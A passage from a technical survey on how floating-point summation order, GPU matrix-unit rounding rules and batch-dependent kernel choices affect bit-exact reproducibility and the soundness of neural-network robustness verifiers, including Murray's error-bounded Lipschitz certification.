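Pipeline depth, another common tuning setting, has no such effect. It sets how many passes ahead the kernel starts loading data from memory. A deeper pipeline brings the values for pass 10 onto the chip sooner, but the kernel still adds them after those of pass 9, to the same accumulator. Yang and colleagues say this holds as long as the compiler moves only the loads and leaves the chain of additions intact. Cooper and colleagues also found that pipeline depth left the bits unchanged, but they caution that they observed this in only one version of the Triton compiler and that no specification guarantees it.

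### The same input in another batch or on another GPU

A server usually collects inputs that arrive close together and processes them as a batch. Each input becomes one or more rows of a larger matrix, and a matrix library picks a kernel based on the matrix's size. NVIDIA's cuBLAS makes this choice with a closed cost model. Cooper and colleagues computed the same row at twelve batch sizes from 1 to 64 and compared each result with the one for a batch of one. With cuBLAS, the row's bits differed at eleven of the twelve sizes, for all six layer shapes on all three GPUs.

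Attention kernels behave similarly. According to *Detent* (2026), FlashAttention-3 derives both its number of splits and its tile width from the batch. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) traces through a kernel's source code how the number of splits depends on the batch size. A kernel could use one fixed split for every batch size, but according to *CoRun* (2026), always splitting creates unnecessary work for large batches, and never splitting leaves the GPU underused for a batch of one.

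These measurements come from language-model serving, but image classifiers call the same matrix libraries. Batch size is part of the environment E in Szász and colleagues' notation. A user who tests a certified image by itself may never run the kernel that handles it in a batch of 32.

The output can also depend on the GPU model. Cooper and colleagues applied a common rule that sizes the split to fill the available processors. For one layer, this gave 2 parts on an A100, 8 on an L40S and 16 on an H100, and the outputs differed between GPUs for four of six layers. Autotuners time many configurations on the machine and keep the fastest, so their choice can also vary by chance. One such search picked the same configuration on all three GPUs for only three of nine matrix shapes. When the researchers repeated it on one A100, the chosen configuration changed for one shape because two candidates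 were almost equally fast.

Once the program has made these choices, the sum is repeatable, but atomic additions can change the order from run to run. Each block adds its partial sum to a shared memory location as soon as it finishes, so the order depends on thread scheduling. If S blocks add to a location that starts at zero, there are S!/2 distinct orders, because swapping the first two additions doesn't change the sum. Four blocks have 12 possible orders, and sixteen have about 10^13. Cooper and colleagues ran an atomic split-K kernel 50 times on each of 18 combinations of layer and GPU. In 15 combinations, every run gave a different output. The other three, all for the same layer, gave the same output in every run.

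Atomic sums are uncommon when current language models make predictions, according to *God Does Not Play Dice*. They also offer little benefit here, since Cooper and colleagues' fixed-order version was slightly faster than the atomic one. So for most deployed networks, uncertainty about the order of summation comes from the choice of kernel, and a rerun on the same machine with the same batch size will not reveal it.

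### Recovering the order by testing

Libraries rarely document their summation orders, but suitable inputs can reveal them. *Revealing Floating-Point Accumulation Orders in Software/Hardware Implementations* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2024) presents FPRev, a tool that fills a list with ones and replaces two entries with M and −M, for a huge M (2^127 in float32). Any ones that the program adds to M or −M before the pair cancels are lost to rounding, so the output is the number of ones that remain.

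The list M, 1, −M, 1 distinguishes the three groupings in the table above:

- Adding in order gives ((M + 1) − M) + 1 = 1.
- Adding in halves gives (M + 1) + (−M + 1) = 0.
- Adding alternate terms gives (M − M) + (1 + 1) = 2.

Subtracting the output from n gives the number of terms in the smallest branch of the summation tree that contains both M and −M. Testing all n(n − 1)/2 pairs of positions determines the whole tree. FPRev skips redundant pairs and needs only n − 1 tests for a sequential sum.

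Xie and colleagues ran FPRev on NumPy with three CPUs and on PyTorch with three NVIDIA GPUs. Each library's plain summation function added terms in the same order on all the devices tested, but the order for matrix products varied between devices. For an 8 × 8 matrix times a vector, NumPy added the terms in two interleaved groups on two of the CPUs and in sequence on the third. FPRev assumes a fixed order, so it cannot handle atomic additions or programs whose order of addition depends on the values.

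Yang and colleagues reconstructed cuBLAS's matrix multiplication. To find where the library split a 576-term dot product, they placed a tiny number at the start and moved a large pair, +L and −L, along the remaining terms. The tiny number vanished from the result as long as the pair began in the same part. It first reappeared when the pair reached position 192, which showed where the first split was. *Hawkeye* (2026) applies a related test to the order of additions inside matrix units.

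Yang and colleagues' reconstruction matched cuBLAS bit for bit on all but 60 of 110,813 random float16 matrix shapes on one GPU. They traced the 60 failures to a bug in cuBLAS. For dot products of 8,648 terms, the library split the work into nine blocks of 960 terms and omitted the last eight terms. PyTorch's ordinary matrix multiplication cannot call the affected routine, but a program that calls cuBLAS directly can trigger the bug. No allowance for rounding covers this error, because the missing terms can be of any size.

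Some libraries multiply matrices without computing dot products. Strassen-like algorithms save multiplications by first adding blocks of the matrices, and Manino and colleagues note that the Winograd and Fourier methods for convolution also give different outputs. A test can detect a Strassen-like algorithm by setting a row of the first matrix to zero. Ordinary dot products then return exact zeros, while Strassen's method usually leaves small rounding errors. But Demmel, Henry and colleagues (2026) concede in *How to grade the accuracy of the BLAS* that a Strassen-like library that checks for zero rows also returns exact zeros. They had hoped to identify the algorithm behind any matrix library, but gave up and now grade only the size of its errors.

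They are cautious mainly because a library may switch algorithms depending on the matrix size, the hardware or the input itself. For example, when cuBLAS emulates high precision on low-precision hardware, it inspects the matrices and falls back to conventional floating point if it cannot guarantee the accuracy. A library could therefore use different algorithms for two inputs in the same perturbation region, and testing one input would not reveal which algorithm it uses for the other.

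### What a verifier would need to know

To reproduce a deployed network bit for bit, a verifier would need the following:

| Information | Who decides it | In the ONNX file? |
|---|---|---|
| Layers, original weights and number types | The person who exports the model | Yes |
| Folded weights and constants | The compiler | Only if the compiler writes a new file |
| One rounding or two per multiply-add | The compiler or library | No |
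| Thread layout in ordinary sums | The compiler or autotuner | No |
| Cuts in each dot product, and the format of partial sums | The library or autotuner, often from the batch size and GPU | No |
| Block width in fused attention | The kernel or autotuner, sometimes from the batch size | No |

Yang and colleagues show that a compact record can hold this information for a matrix product. Their descriptor lists where the kernel splits the sum, how many products each instruction adds at once, where the leftover terms go and which formats hold the partial sums. Two kernels with equal descriptors should return the same bits. They only outline such a record for attention.

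An ONNX file holds none of this because it is meant to describe a model independently of the device. Most of the decisions in the table come later, when someone compiles the model or when a batch arrives. Drivers assemble some GPU code when it loads, so a driver update can change the arithmetic of an installed program. ONNX's device-independent description is also incomplete. It records the data type of every tensor but does not define what an operation should do when a result falls outside that type's range, according to *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025).

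More precise operator definitions would remove some of these gaps but not the dependence on the batch. The second version of VNN-LIB requires the model format to define each network output as one mathematical function of the inputs. If the server changes kernels with the batch size, no single function of one image describes its scores.

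## Tests of hardware: reduced-precision matrix units

Knowing how a kernel splits and orders a sum is not enough to predict the result on a matrix unit, because a single instruction adds several products at once, under rounding rules that manufacturers mostly leave undocumented. Researchers have inferred these rules by testing the units on chosen numbers. The rules differ between vendors and between hardware generations from the same vendor.

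### Formats narrower than float32

Matrix units get much of their speed from narrow inputs. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, list the formats available on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, which include these:

| Format | Precision (bits) | Unit roundoff u | Smallest normal number | Largest number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF32 | 11 | 2^-11 | 2^-126 | 3.4 × 10^38 |
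| float16 | 11 | 2^-11 | 2^-14 | 65,504 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 2^-8 | 2^-126 | 3.4 × 10^38 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 2^-4 | 2^-6 | 448 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 3 | 2^-3 | 2^-14 | 57,344 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 2^-2 | 1 | 6 |

In a name such as E4M3, the digits give the number of exponent bits and stored significand bits. FP4 has only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Block-scaled formats make it usable by giving each block of neighbouring numbers a shared scale factor. A block has 32 numbers in the MX formats of the Open Compute Project, an industry group, and 16 in NVIDIA's NVFP4. If the software sets the scale from the largest number in the block, changing one input can alter the rounding of all the others in that block. Khattak and Mikaitis did not test FP4 arithmetic.

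With TF32, numbers stay in memory as float32, but the matrix unit uses only 11 bits of each significand. PyTorch has one setting that allows this for matrix products and another for convolutions. Version 1.12 turned the matrix-product setting off by default and left the convolution setting on. The ONNX file lists the tensors as float32 whether or not TF32 is used.

AMD's MI300 has similar instructions. Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani (2026), in *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores*, found that these instructions cut off each input's extra bits instead of rounding. An input of 1 + 2^-10 + 2^-11 became 1 + 2^-10, whereas rounding to nearest with ties to even would give 1 + 2^-9. Each input can therefore lose up to 2^-10 of its value, and a product can lose nearly 2^-9 of its value, about 33,000 times the error limit for a float32 multiplication.

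### What one instruction does

A matrix instruction computes D = AB + C for small matrices. Each element of D is a short dot product added to an existing value:

d = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_k b_k + c

Here c, the accumulator, usually holds the running sum from earlier instructions. On NVIDIA's V100, the first GPU with tensor cores, the unit adds four float16 products and c together. It works in four steps:

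1. It multiplies each pair exactly. Two 11-bit significands give a product of at most 22 bits, which fits in float32.
2. It finds the largest exponent among the products and c, and shifts the other significands right to line up with it. Any bits shifted past the end of the adder are lost.
3. It adds the aligned significands as if they were integers.
4. It normalises the total, which means shifting it until the leading 1 is in its standard place, and cuts it to float32 precision.

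A chain of ordinary additions would normalise and round after every term. Khattak and Mikaitis explain that the circuitry for this is relatively expensive and that AI workloads tend to tolerate rounding errors. The IEEE 754 standard also permits skipping these intermediate steps, because it does not specify the order or internal precision for sums of several terms. NVIDIA's documentation stated only that accumulation was done "with at least single precision" and did not specify the order, the rounding or the handling of subnormal inputs.

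An open design would remove the need for guesswork. *Ten-Four* (Rout, 2025) describes an open-source unit with the same stages. The unit keeps two extra bits during alignment and a "sticky" bit that records whether anything nonzero was shifted out. It rounds the result to nearest.

### Inferring the rules from chosen inputs

Fasi, Higham and colleagues (2021), in *Numerical behavior of NVIDIA tensor cores*, designed inputs for which each possible rule would give a different output. On the V100, three of their tests went as follows:

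- They set all eight factors to 1 − 2^-11. The unit returned exactly four times the square of this number, which float16 cannot hold, so it does not round the products to float16.
- They set one of the five terms to 1 and the other four to 2^-24. The exact sum is 1 + 2^-22, but the unit returned 1 wherever they put the 1. It therefore aligns every term to the largest before adding anything. If it had added two small terms first, their sum of 2^-23 would have survived.
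- They added 2^-23 + 2^-24 to 2, which should round up to 2 + 2^-22. The unit returned 2, and −2 when they reversed the signs, so it truncates towards zero.

*An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025) automates the search for such inputs by expressing three generations of tensor cores as logical formulas and using an SMT solver, a program that decides whether formulas can be satisfied. The formulas can also be used to prove other properties of the hardware, which is closer to what a verifier needs than a list of test results.

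Targeted tests can find only the features that someone thought to test for. Khattak and Mikaitis therefore built a software model from such tests, compared it with the GPU on random inputs, and revised it whenever the two disagreed. A model based on the targeted tests alone gave the wrong bits for 22.5% of 100,000 random inputs on the V100 and for 13% on the H100. The revised models, which cover eleven GPUs, matched the hardware on every input tested, including in runs of ten million inputs.

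The targeted tests had missed that the unit does not normalise products before adding them, so the sum can depend on the factors as well as the product. On the V100, adding 2^-23 twice to 1.5 × 1.5 gives 2.25 + 2^-22, but adding it twice to 1 × 2.25 gives 2.25. The researchers learned of another feature, a limit on how products in the subnormal range are aligned, after a GitHub user reported a mismatch.

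Khattak and colleagues used the same method on AMD hardware. Their MI300 model needed four revisions, one of them prompted by a single mismatch in 1.25 million inputs. After ten million inputs without a mismatch, they put the chance that a random input exposes an error below about 1.4 × 10^-6. This is strong evidence for ordinary use, but the bound assumes random inputs, so it does not apply to an attacker who chooses a network's weights.

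These models also contradict an assumption that Yang and colleagues made when they reconstructed cuBLAS, that the sum inside one instruction is exact until a single final rounding. Their reconstruction matched cuBLAS bit for bit, but this does not confirm the assumption, because both kernels ran on the same matrix unit and would have shared any loss of precision inside it.

### Differences between generations and vendors

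For float16 inputs and float32 output, the published models give these rules:

| Unit | Products added at once | Fractional bits kept while adding products | Final rounding | Subnormals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA V100 | 4 | 23 | truncation | kept |
| NVIDIA A100 | 8 | 24 | truncation | kept |
| NVIDIA H100, B200 | 16 | 25 | truncation | kept |
| AMD MI100 | 4 | all | to nearest | kept |
| AMD MI210, MI250 | 4, in pairs | 23, rounded after each addition | to nearest | flushed |
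| AMD MI300 | 8 | 24 | to nearest | kept |

The internal sum, including carry bits, is 28 bits wide on the V100, 30 on the A100 and 32 on the H100. Khattak and colleagues found that the MI100 loses nothing before the final rounding, whereas earlier researchers had reported three extra alignment bits.

Three small sums distinguish the NVIDIA generations. In each, the accumulator holds 1 and the products are tiny. The first two sums equal exactly 1 + 2^-23, the next float32 number above 1, which is also the nearest float32 number to the exact result of the third.

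| Unit | 1 + two products of 2^-24 | 1 + four products of 2^-25 | 1 + one product of 3 × 2^-25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A100 | 1 + 2^-23 | 1 | 1 |
| H100, B200 | 1 + 2^-23 | 1 + 2^-23 | 1 |
| MI100, MI250, MI300 | 1 + 2^-23 | 1 + 2^-23 | 1 + 2^-23 |

In the first sum, the V100 has no bit for 2^-24 after alignment with 1, so it drops both products. The A100 has one more bit and keeps them. In the third sum, the H100 keeps the whole product while adding but then truncates the total, while the AMD units round it up.

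The AMD units agree here only because the 1 is in the accumulator. If the 1 is itself a product, the MI300 returns 1 for the third sum, and the MI250 can lose both small terms in the first sum, depending on which products it pairs. The MI300 also rounds towards minus infinity when it aligns a small accumulator with larger products. A product of 1 plus an accumulator of 3 × 2^-25 gives 1, but reversing both signs gives −(1 + 2^-23). A verifier for this unit therefore cannot assume that negating every term negates the sum.

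Very large values cause bigger differences in results. The bfloat16 products 2^129 and −2^129 cancel to 0 on the MI100, but the MI250 and MI300 treat each product as infinite and return NaN, the code for an undefined result.

FP8 shows the widest gap between generations. The H100's native FP8 instruction keeps 13 fractional bits while adding, and the B200's keeps 25. If the accumulator holds 1 and the instruction adds 32 products of 2^-14, the exact total is 1 + 2^-9, or about 1.002. The B200 returns this total, but the H100 drops every product and returns 1. The H100's result also depends on which instruction the kernel uses. It can run FP8 through a different instruction that converts the inputs to float16 and sums the products before adding the accumulator, which gives 1 + 2^-9.

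Some matrix instructions follow the standard. AMD's float32 and NVIDIA's float64 instructions behave like chains of ordinary fused multiply-adds, so a verifier could treat them like any other fixed order of additions.

### Larger inputs that give smaller sums

A sum is monotonic if increasing one of its terms never decreases the result. Exact sums are monotonic, and so are chains of IEEE additions in any fixed order, because rounding a larger number never gives a smaller result. Mikaitis (2023), in *Monotonicity of Multi-Term Floating-Point Adders*, proved that sums of four or more terms can be non-monotonic when a unit adds them at limited precision without normalising the intermediate results. Units that add exactly and round once, like the MI100, are monotonic.

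Mikaitis demonstrated the failure on an A100 by adding eight products, each equal to 1, to an accumulator. The unit returned 33,554,436 when the accumulator started at 33,554,430 but 33,554,432 when it started at 33,554,432, so increasing the starting value by 2 reduced the result by 4.

The larger accumulator is exactly 2^25, where the exponent goes up by one. Just below 2^25, the A100's adder works in steps of 1, so it includes all eight products in the sum. From 2^25 upwards, it works in steps of 2 and discards each product separately before summing them.

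Mikaitis notes that interval arithmetic is affected, and gives an example in which decreasing one term raises the lower end of the computed interval. Mikaitis does not discuss neural-network verifiers, but the same problem could affect them. A verifier might try to cover the deployed arithmetic by running the real kernel on the inputs that give the smallest exact sum and on those that give the largest, then assuming that every other output lies between the two results. This assumption is valid only if the kernel's arithmetic is monotonic.

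For the A100, let the accumulator range from 33,554,430 to 33,554,436 while the eight products stay at 1:

| Accumulator | Exact sum | A100 result |
|---|---|---|
| 33,554,430 (lower end) | 33,554,438 | 33,554,436 |
| 33,554,432 | 33,554,440 | 33,554,432 |
| 33,554,436 (upper end) | 33,554,444 | 33,554,436 |

Both ends give the same result, so the verifier would conclude that the output never changes. If a rival class has a constant score of 33,554,436, the margin is 0 at both ends, which just meets the requirement that it be nonnegative, but it falls to −4 in between. In exact arithmetic the margin is at least 2 throughout, so a verifier that assumes real numbers would also issue a false certificate. A verifier that computes bounds on the exact sum and widens them by a valid rounding allowance doesn't need monotonicity.

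### Worst-case bounds on long sums

The size of that allowance depends mainly on the precision of the accumulator. For a dot product of n terms, the allowance is γₙ, or (1 + u)^n − 1, times the sum of the absolute products. A neuron connected to every value in a 32 × 32 colour image adds 3,072 products. In float16, n × u is then 3,072 × 2^-11 = 1.5. This makes γₙ about 3.5, so the bound allows an error about 3.5 times the largest value the dot product could have and cannot establish its sign. Murray observes that such bounds become useless once n × u reaches 1.

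The bound is pessimistic, but float16 sums can have large errors. Adding 3,072 ones in sequence gives 2,048, which is a third too small, because 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048, just as 2^24 + 1 rounds back to 2^24 in float32.

Matrix units avoid most of this error by keeping float16 products exact and accumulating them in roughly float32 precision. Blanchard and others modelled this arithmetic in 2020 as a "block fused multiply-add", whose parameters are the matrix sizes and the precisions of the inputs and accumulator. Fasi and colleagues' tests of the V100 are consistent with the model's limit of four rounding errors per output element.

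The newer bit-accurate models make it possible to work out a bound for each unit. On the H100, for inputs in the normal range:

1. Aligning the terms costs each of the 16 smaller ones less than 2^-25 of the largest, or 16 × 2^-25 in total.
2. Truncating the result costs less than another 2^-23 of it. The two losses add up to at most 5 × 2^-23 of the sum of absolute values.
3. A dot product of 3,072 terms takes 192 instructions, so the total is about 960 × 2^-23, or 0.00011.

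The same calculation for other units, ignoring the small compounding of errors, gives:

| Arithmetic for 3,072 terms | Worst-case error, relative to the sum of absolute products |
|---|---|
| Float16 throughout | 3.5 |
| Float32 throughout | 0.00018 |
| Float16 inputs, V100 | 0.00046 |
| Float16 inputs, A100 | 0.00023 |
| Float16 inputs, H100 or B200 | 0.00011 |
| FP8 inputs, H100's own FP8 instruction | roughly 0.4 |
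| FP8 inputs, B200 | 0.00010 |

These figures leave out the error from converting the inputs. Rounding a float32 weight and a float32 activation to float16 can change their product by about 2^-10, or 0.1%. This error is larger than the accumulation error on any of the float16 units in the table, but it doesn't grow with the number of terms. With FP8 inputs in E4M3, the conversion error can reach about an eighth of each product. If the model file already stores its weights in the narrow format, a verifier can read them exactly, but the network still has to convert its activations between layers.

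Murray's theory does not cover these units as it stands, because it assumes that every addition has a small relative error. Fasi and colleagues had the V100 add 1 and −1 + 2^-24. The exact answer, 2^-24, is representable in float32, but the unit returned 2^-23, a relative error of 100%. The error is still tiny compared with the two terms, so a dot-product bound based on the sum of absolute products keeps its form, but its constant has to come from a model of the particular unit.

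Typical errors also differ between vendors. Truncation shrinks every positive sum, so its errors accumulate in one direction, whereas errors from rounding to nearest partly cancel. Khattak and colleagues simulated high-precision matrix products assembled from float16 pieces. The error on NVIDIA's B200 grew with the length of the dot products. It was consistently larger than on all three AMD generations, even though the B200 keeps more bits during addition than the MI300 does.

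## Proofs about which executions a verifier's bounds cover

A verifier's bounds must contain every result the deployed network can return, but the verifier doesn't have to reproduce the network bit for bit. Szász and colleagues proved that ordinary interval bounds can miss some of these results once the order of additions varies. A classical theorem about dot products gives bounds that hold for every order, and Murray built a certification method on it.

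### An interval that misses the answer

Suppose a network adds 1, 1 and 2^53 in float64, where the gap between neighbouring numbers just above 2^53 is 2. A verifier that uses interval arithmetic with outward rounding and adds the two ones first gets 2 and then 2^53 + 2. Float64 can represent both numbers exactly, so no rounding occurs and the interval is the single point 2^53 + 2.

A runtime that starts from 2^53 first computes 2^53 + 1. This is a tie, which rounds to 2^53. The second 1 disappears in the same way, so the runtime returns 2^53, which is outside the verifier's interval. Szász (2025), in *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks*, compares the three orders:

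| Order | Float64 result | Interval computed in that order |
|---|---|---|
| (2^53 + 1) + 1 | 2^53 | [2^53, 2^53 + 4] |
| (1 + 2^53) + 1 | 2^53 | [2^53, 2^53 + 4] |
| (1 + 1) + 2^53 | 2^53 + 2 | [2^53 + 2, 2^53 + 2] |

Each interval contains the exact sum and the float64 result for its own order. The first two also contain the results of the other orders, but the third doesn't.

Szász and colleagues generalise the example in three propositions about sums of constants, which every neuron's weighted sum includes as a special case:

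- **Proposition 6.1.** An interval computed in any order contains the exact sum. Its lower end is also safe for the deployed network if the verifier uses the order that gives the smallest deployed result, and its upper end is safe if it uses the order that gives the largest.
- **Proposition 6.2.** If the deployed network may add in any order, then under every IEEE rounding mode there are numbers, and an order for the verifier, whose interval misses a possible result.
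- **Proposition 6.3.** Adding from the largest number to the smallest, whether by value or by absolute value, does not always give the smallest deployed result.

The proof of 6.1 works up the tree of additions. Suppose the verifier's intervals for two partial sums contain the runtime's values. The verifier adds the lower ends and rounds down. The runtime adds two numbers that are at least as large and rounds in some mode, so its result can't be lower. The same argument holds for the upper ends and at every node. The argument requires monotonic rounding, so it does not apply to matrix units such as the A100's, where a larger input can give a smaller sum.

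By 6.1, if the deployed network always adds in one known order, interval arithmetic in that order is sound for the deployed execution.

The example for 6.3 is the sum of 2^53 and three copies of 1.25. Adding from the largest down rounds up three times and gives 2^53 + 6, while adding from the smallest up gives 2^53 + 4. This rules out sorting as a way to find the smallest result. An interval computed in sorted order can also be too narrow, as it is for 2^53 − 1, 5 and 2. Adding these from the largest down gives 2^53 + 4 and then 2^53 + 6, both exact, so the interval is the single point 2^53 + 6. A runtime that adds the 2 before the 5 gets 2^53 + 1, which rounds to 2^53, and then 2^53 + 5, which rounds to 2^53 + 4.

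### Why symbolic methods inherit the problem

DeepPoly and CROWN carry formulas rather than ranges through the layers, but for a sum of constants the formula is the sum itself. The implementation evaluates that sum with interval arithmetic in its own order, so 6.2 applies unchanged.

DeepZ uses zonotopes, which describe each neuron as a central value plus multiples of shared error variables. It widens its intervals with a technique from Miné's *Relational Abstract Domains for the Detection of Floating-Point Run-Time Errors* (2004). The technique replaces a floating-point expression with a linear formula over the reals whose coefficients are intervals. In float64, each addition widens the result by about 2^-52 times the size of each operand, plus the smallest positive float64 number.

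That is enough for the three-number example, because the operand 2^53 widens the interval by 2 on each side and the interval then reaches down to 2^53. Szász and colleagues therefore use nine ones. If DeepZ adds them before 2^53, eight of the additions involve only small numbers and widen the interval by almost nothing. The final lower bound is at least 2^53 + 2, but a runtime that starts from 2^53 rounds away each of the nine ones and returns 2^53. The widening depends on the sizes of the partial sums in the verifier's order, and the runtime's partial sums can be far larger.

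### How hard it is to find the extreme order

Proposition 6.1 suggests that a verifier could look for the orders that give the smallest and largest results. Szász and colleagues conjecture that finding them is NP-hard in general, citing Kao and Wang's proof about a related problem, in *Linear-Time Approximation Algorithms for Computing Numerical Summation with Provably Small Errors*.

Kao and Wang measure a summation order by its worst-case error, which is u times the sum of the absolute values of all its partial sums. They proved that finding the order with the smallest worst-case error is NP-hard when the numbers have mixed signs. A verifier instead has to find the largest or smallest result that the runtime actually computes, and an order with a large worst-case error may produce very little actual rounding error.

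For n numbers, Kao and Wang also give a fast algorithm whose worst-case error is at most about 2 log₂ n times the best possible. Good approximations might exist for the verifier's problem too. The verifier needs a number that is no larger than the smallest possible result, and it can compute one without knowing which order produces that result. Szász and colleagues object that an attacker can exploit any mistake a verifier leaves, but an approximation that always errs on the safe side makes no such mistakes.

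### A bound that holds in every order

For a dot product of n terms, the classical bound is

|computed result − exact result| ≤ γₙ × (|w₁z₁| + … + |wₙzₙ|), where γₙ = (1 + u)^n − 1

plus a tiny allowance for products that underflow. The w's are weights and the z's are the neuron's inputs. The bound follows from counting roundings:

1. The processor rounds each product once, which multiplies it by some factor 1 + d with |d| ≤ u.
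2. The product then passes through at most n − 1 additions, because a tree with n leaves has no longer path. Each addition multiplies it by another such factor.
3. The computed result is therefore the exact sum with each product multiplied by at most n factors. Together, these can change a product by at most γₙ times its size.

This argument holds for a tree of any shape. In a sequential sum, later products pass through fewer additions and so have smaller error factors. *Probabilistic Error Analysis for Inner Products* (2019) lists these factors, down to γ₂ for the last product. A different order would give the small factors to other products, but γₙ is large enough for every product in any order.

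Fused multiply-adds only remove roundings, so the bound covers them too. *Floating point numbers are real numbers* (2016) derives separate bounds for fused and separately rounded products, and the latter are slightly worse. *Providing Accuracy Guarantees for the Fixed-Point Emulation of Matrix Multiplication* (Brower, Caday and Gunnels, 2026) cites a sharper version by Jeannerod and Rump that replaces γₙ with n × u and does not assume fused operations.

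In the example with 1, 1 and 2^53, n is 3 and the absolute values add up to 2^53 + 2, so the bound is slightly more than 3. Every order must therefore give a result within about 3 of 2^53 + 2, and 2^53 is within that range. Multiplying by a weight of 1 needs no rounding, so γ₂ would also work. It gives a bound of slightly more than 2, and the actual error in 2^53 is exactly 2.

The bound is usually much looser than this, because rounding errors partly cancel. Brower and colleagues estimate typical errors by treating the roundings as independent random variables. When terms of equal size cancel, their formulas give a bad order of addition a larger typical error than an average order, by a factor that grows like the square root of the number of terms. The worst-case bound is the same for both orders. Probabilistic bounds are narrower, but they rely on assumptions about how the errors are distributed.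 Someone who chooses the weights can violate those assumptions by making every rounding go the same way, as happens when 1s are added to 2^53 one at a time.

### From one dot product to a network

Murray applies this bound to Lipschitz-based certification. If a margin has Lipschitz constant L, moving the input by a Euclidean distance of ε changes the margin by at most L × ε. In real arithmetic, checking that the margin at x is greater than L × ε therefore proves that no input within ε of x changes the prediction.

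A floating-point network has no useful Lipschitz constant, because rounding can move the output by a fixed step however close two inputs are. A neuron that adds 2^24 to its input has a constant of 1 in real arithmetic. In float32, an input of 1 produces a tie that rounds to 2^24, but the next larger input, 1 + 2^-23, gives 2^24 + 2. The input changed by 2^-23 and the output by 2, so the constant would have to be at least 2^24.

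Murray therefore keeps the constant of the real-number network and separately bounds how far the floating-point network can stray from it. The bound has to hold for every input in the region. For a network with ReLU activations, the calculation starts with the size of the values in each layer:

r₀ = ‖x‖ + ε

r_ℓ = ‖W_ℓ‖ r_(ℓ−1) + ‖b_ℓ‖

Here W_ℓ and b_ℓ are the weights and biases of layer ℓ. The norm of a matrix is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. For every input in the region, the output vector of layer ℓ has length at most r_ℓ in real arithmetic.

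The deviation D_ℓ bounds the distance between the floating-point and real outputs of layer ℓ:

D₀ = 0

D_ℓ = α_ℓ D_(ℓ−1) + β_ℓ

α_ℓ = ‖W_ℓ‖ + κ ‖|W_ℓ|‖

β_ℓ = κ ‖|W_ℓ|‖ r_(ℓ−1) + u‖b_ℓ‖ + a tiny underflow term

The factor α_ℓ is the most that a layer can magnify the deviation in its input, and β_ℓ is the rounding error that the layer adds. The matrix |W_ℓ| contains the absolute values of the weights, because each rounding error is proportional to the magnitude of a product and the errors need not cancel when the products do. For a layer with n inputs, the constant κ equals (1 + u)^(n+1) − 1, which is the dot-product factor with one more rounding for adding the bias.

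D₀ is zero because the network receives x exactly, as a list of floating-point numbers. The deployed network can only receive numbers that the format can represent.

### Excluding overflow

The error bound fails if a sum overflows to infinity, and whether it overflows can also depend on the order of operations. In float32, 2^127 + 2^127 − 2^127 overflows when a processor works from left to right, because 2^128 is just above the largest finite number. The result is 2^127 if the processor subtracts first.

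Murray bounds the sum of absolute products for every neuron, using r_(ℓ−1) + D_(ℓ−1) as the largest possible length of the layer's floating-point input. The layer cannot overflow if this sum, multiplied by 1 + γₙ and with the largest bias added, is below the format's largest finite number. In the example, the absolute values add up to 3 × 2^127, so the verifier rejects the network.

The overflow check uses the deviation bound, and the deviation bound assumes that nothing overflows. Murray avoids circularity by alternating between the two. The first layer's check needs only D₀, which is zero. Once that check passes, D₁ is valid, and the second layer's check can use it.

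### The certification inequality

A verifier certifies x if, for every rival class,

m̂(x) − L × ε − E_ctr − E_ball > 0

The inequality comes from a chain of three steps that starts at an arbitrary input x′ in the region and ends at x:

1. The floating-point margin at x′ can be lower than the real margin at x′ by at most E_ball. This term has to cover the whole region, so its r and D values start from ‖x‖ + ε.
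2. The real margin at x′ can be lower than the real margin at x by at most L × ε. Only this step uses the Lipschitz constant.
3. The real margin at x can be lower than m̂(x), the margin that the verifier measured in floating point, by at most E_ctr. This term concerns x alone, so its values start from ‖x‖.

Each E comes from applying the recursion once more to the last layer, for the difference between two scores. The scores come from separate dot products whose errors may have opposite signs, so Murray adds the absolute values of the two classes' weights, where the real-number calculation would subtract one row of weights from the other.

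The toy network from the beginning has a margin of 2·h2 − h1 − 1, which is 0.8 at a = 0.6 and b = 0.4. Suppose class A's score is this margin and class B's is always 0. The first layer has a spectral norm of √2 and the last one √5, so L is √10, or about 3.16. With ε = 0.1, the terms are:

| Term | Value | In float32 | In float16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| m̂(x) | about 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| L × ε | 0.316 | 0.316 | 0.316 |
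| E_ctr | 17.5u | 0.0000010 | 0.0086 |
| E_ball | 19.8u | 0.0000012 | 0.0097 |
| What remains | | 0.484 | 0.466 |

The verifier certifies the input in both formats. For a larger network, the error terms grow with the number of inputs per layer, through κ, and with the product of the spectral norms. They also grow with the biases, and a network can contain large biases that cancel in real arithmetic. Such biases leave L and the real margin unchanged but make E_ctr and E_ball much larger.

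The verifier must never underestimate L or the norms. Power iteration, the usual way to compute a spectral norm, approaches it from below, so Murray uses Gram iteration, which approaches it from above. Each iteration multiplies the current matrix by its own transpose, which squares the spectral norm. The square root of the sum of the squared entries is always an upper bound on the current matrix's spectral norm. Taking further roots to undo the squarings gives an upper bound on the original norm, and this bound tightens with each iteration. For the toy network's first layer, it falls from 2 to 1.68 after one iteration and 1.54 after two, while the true norm is 1.414. Murray runs the multiplications in float64 and adds a bound on their rounding error, so the result remains an upper bound.

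### Replacing worst cases with measurements

D_ℓ accumulates worst-case errors from layer to layer and can far exceed the real deviation. To reduce it, Murray runs the network at x in both float32 and float64 before deployment. Murray then replaces the worst-case value in E_ctr with the distance between the two runs' outputs at the last hidden layer, plus the float64 run's own small D.

No single measurement can do the same for E_ball, because E_ball covers inputs that nobody has run. The float64 run can still give smaller values of r. The verifier takes the measured length of each layer's output, then adds the furthest that any input in the region could move that output and the float64 run's error.

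A verifier can measure m̂(x) on a CPU and certify a deployment that adds terms in a different order, provided that both follow the same error model. This works because the measured run is used only to establish the real margin at x, and E_ball then covers other executions, including those at x itself.

Murray's machine-checked proof covers only sequential addition. For other orders, Murray relies on the textbook dot-product bound, whose any-order version has not been checked in Rocq. This part of the argument therefore has weaker support, though the risk is small because the result is old and its proof is short.

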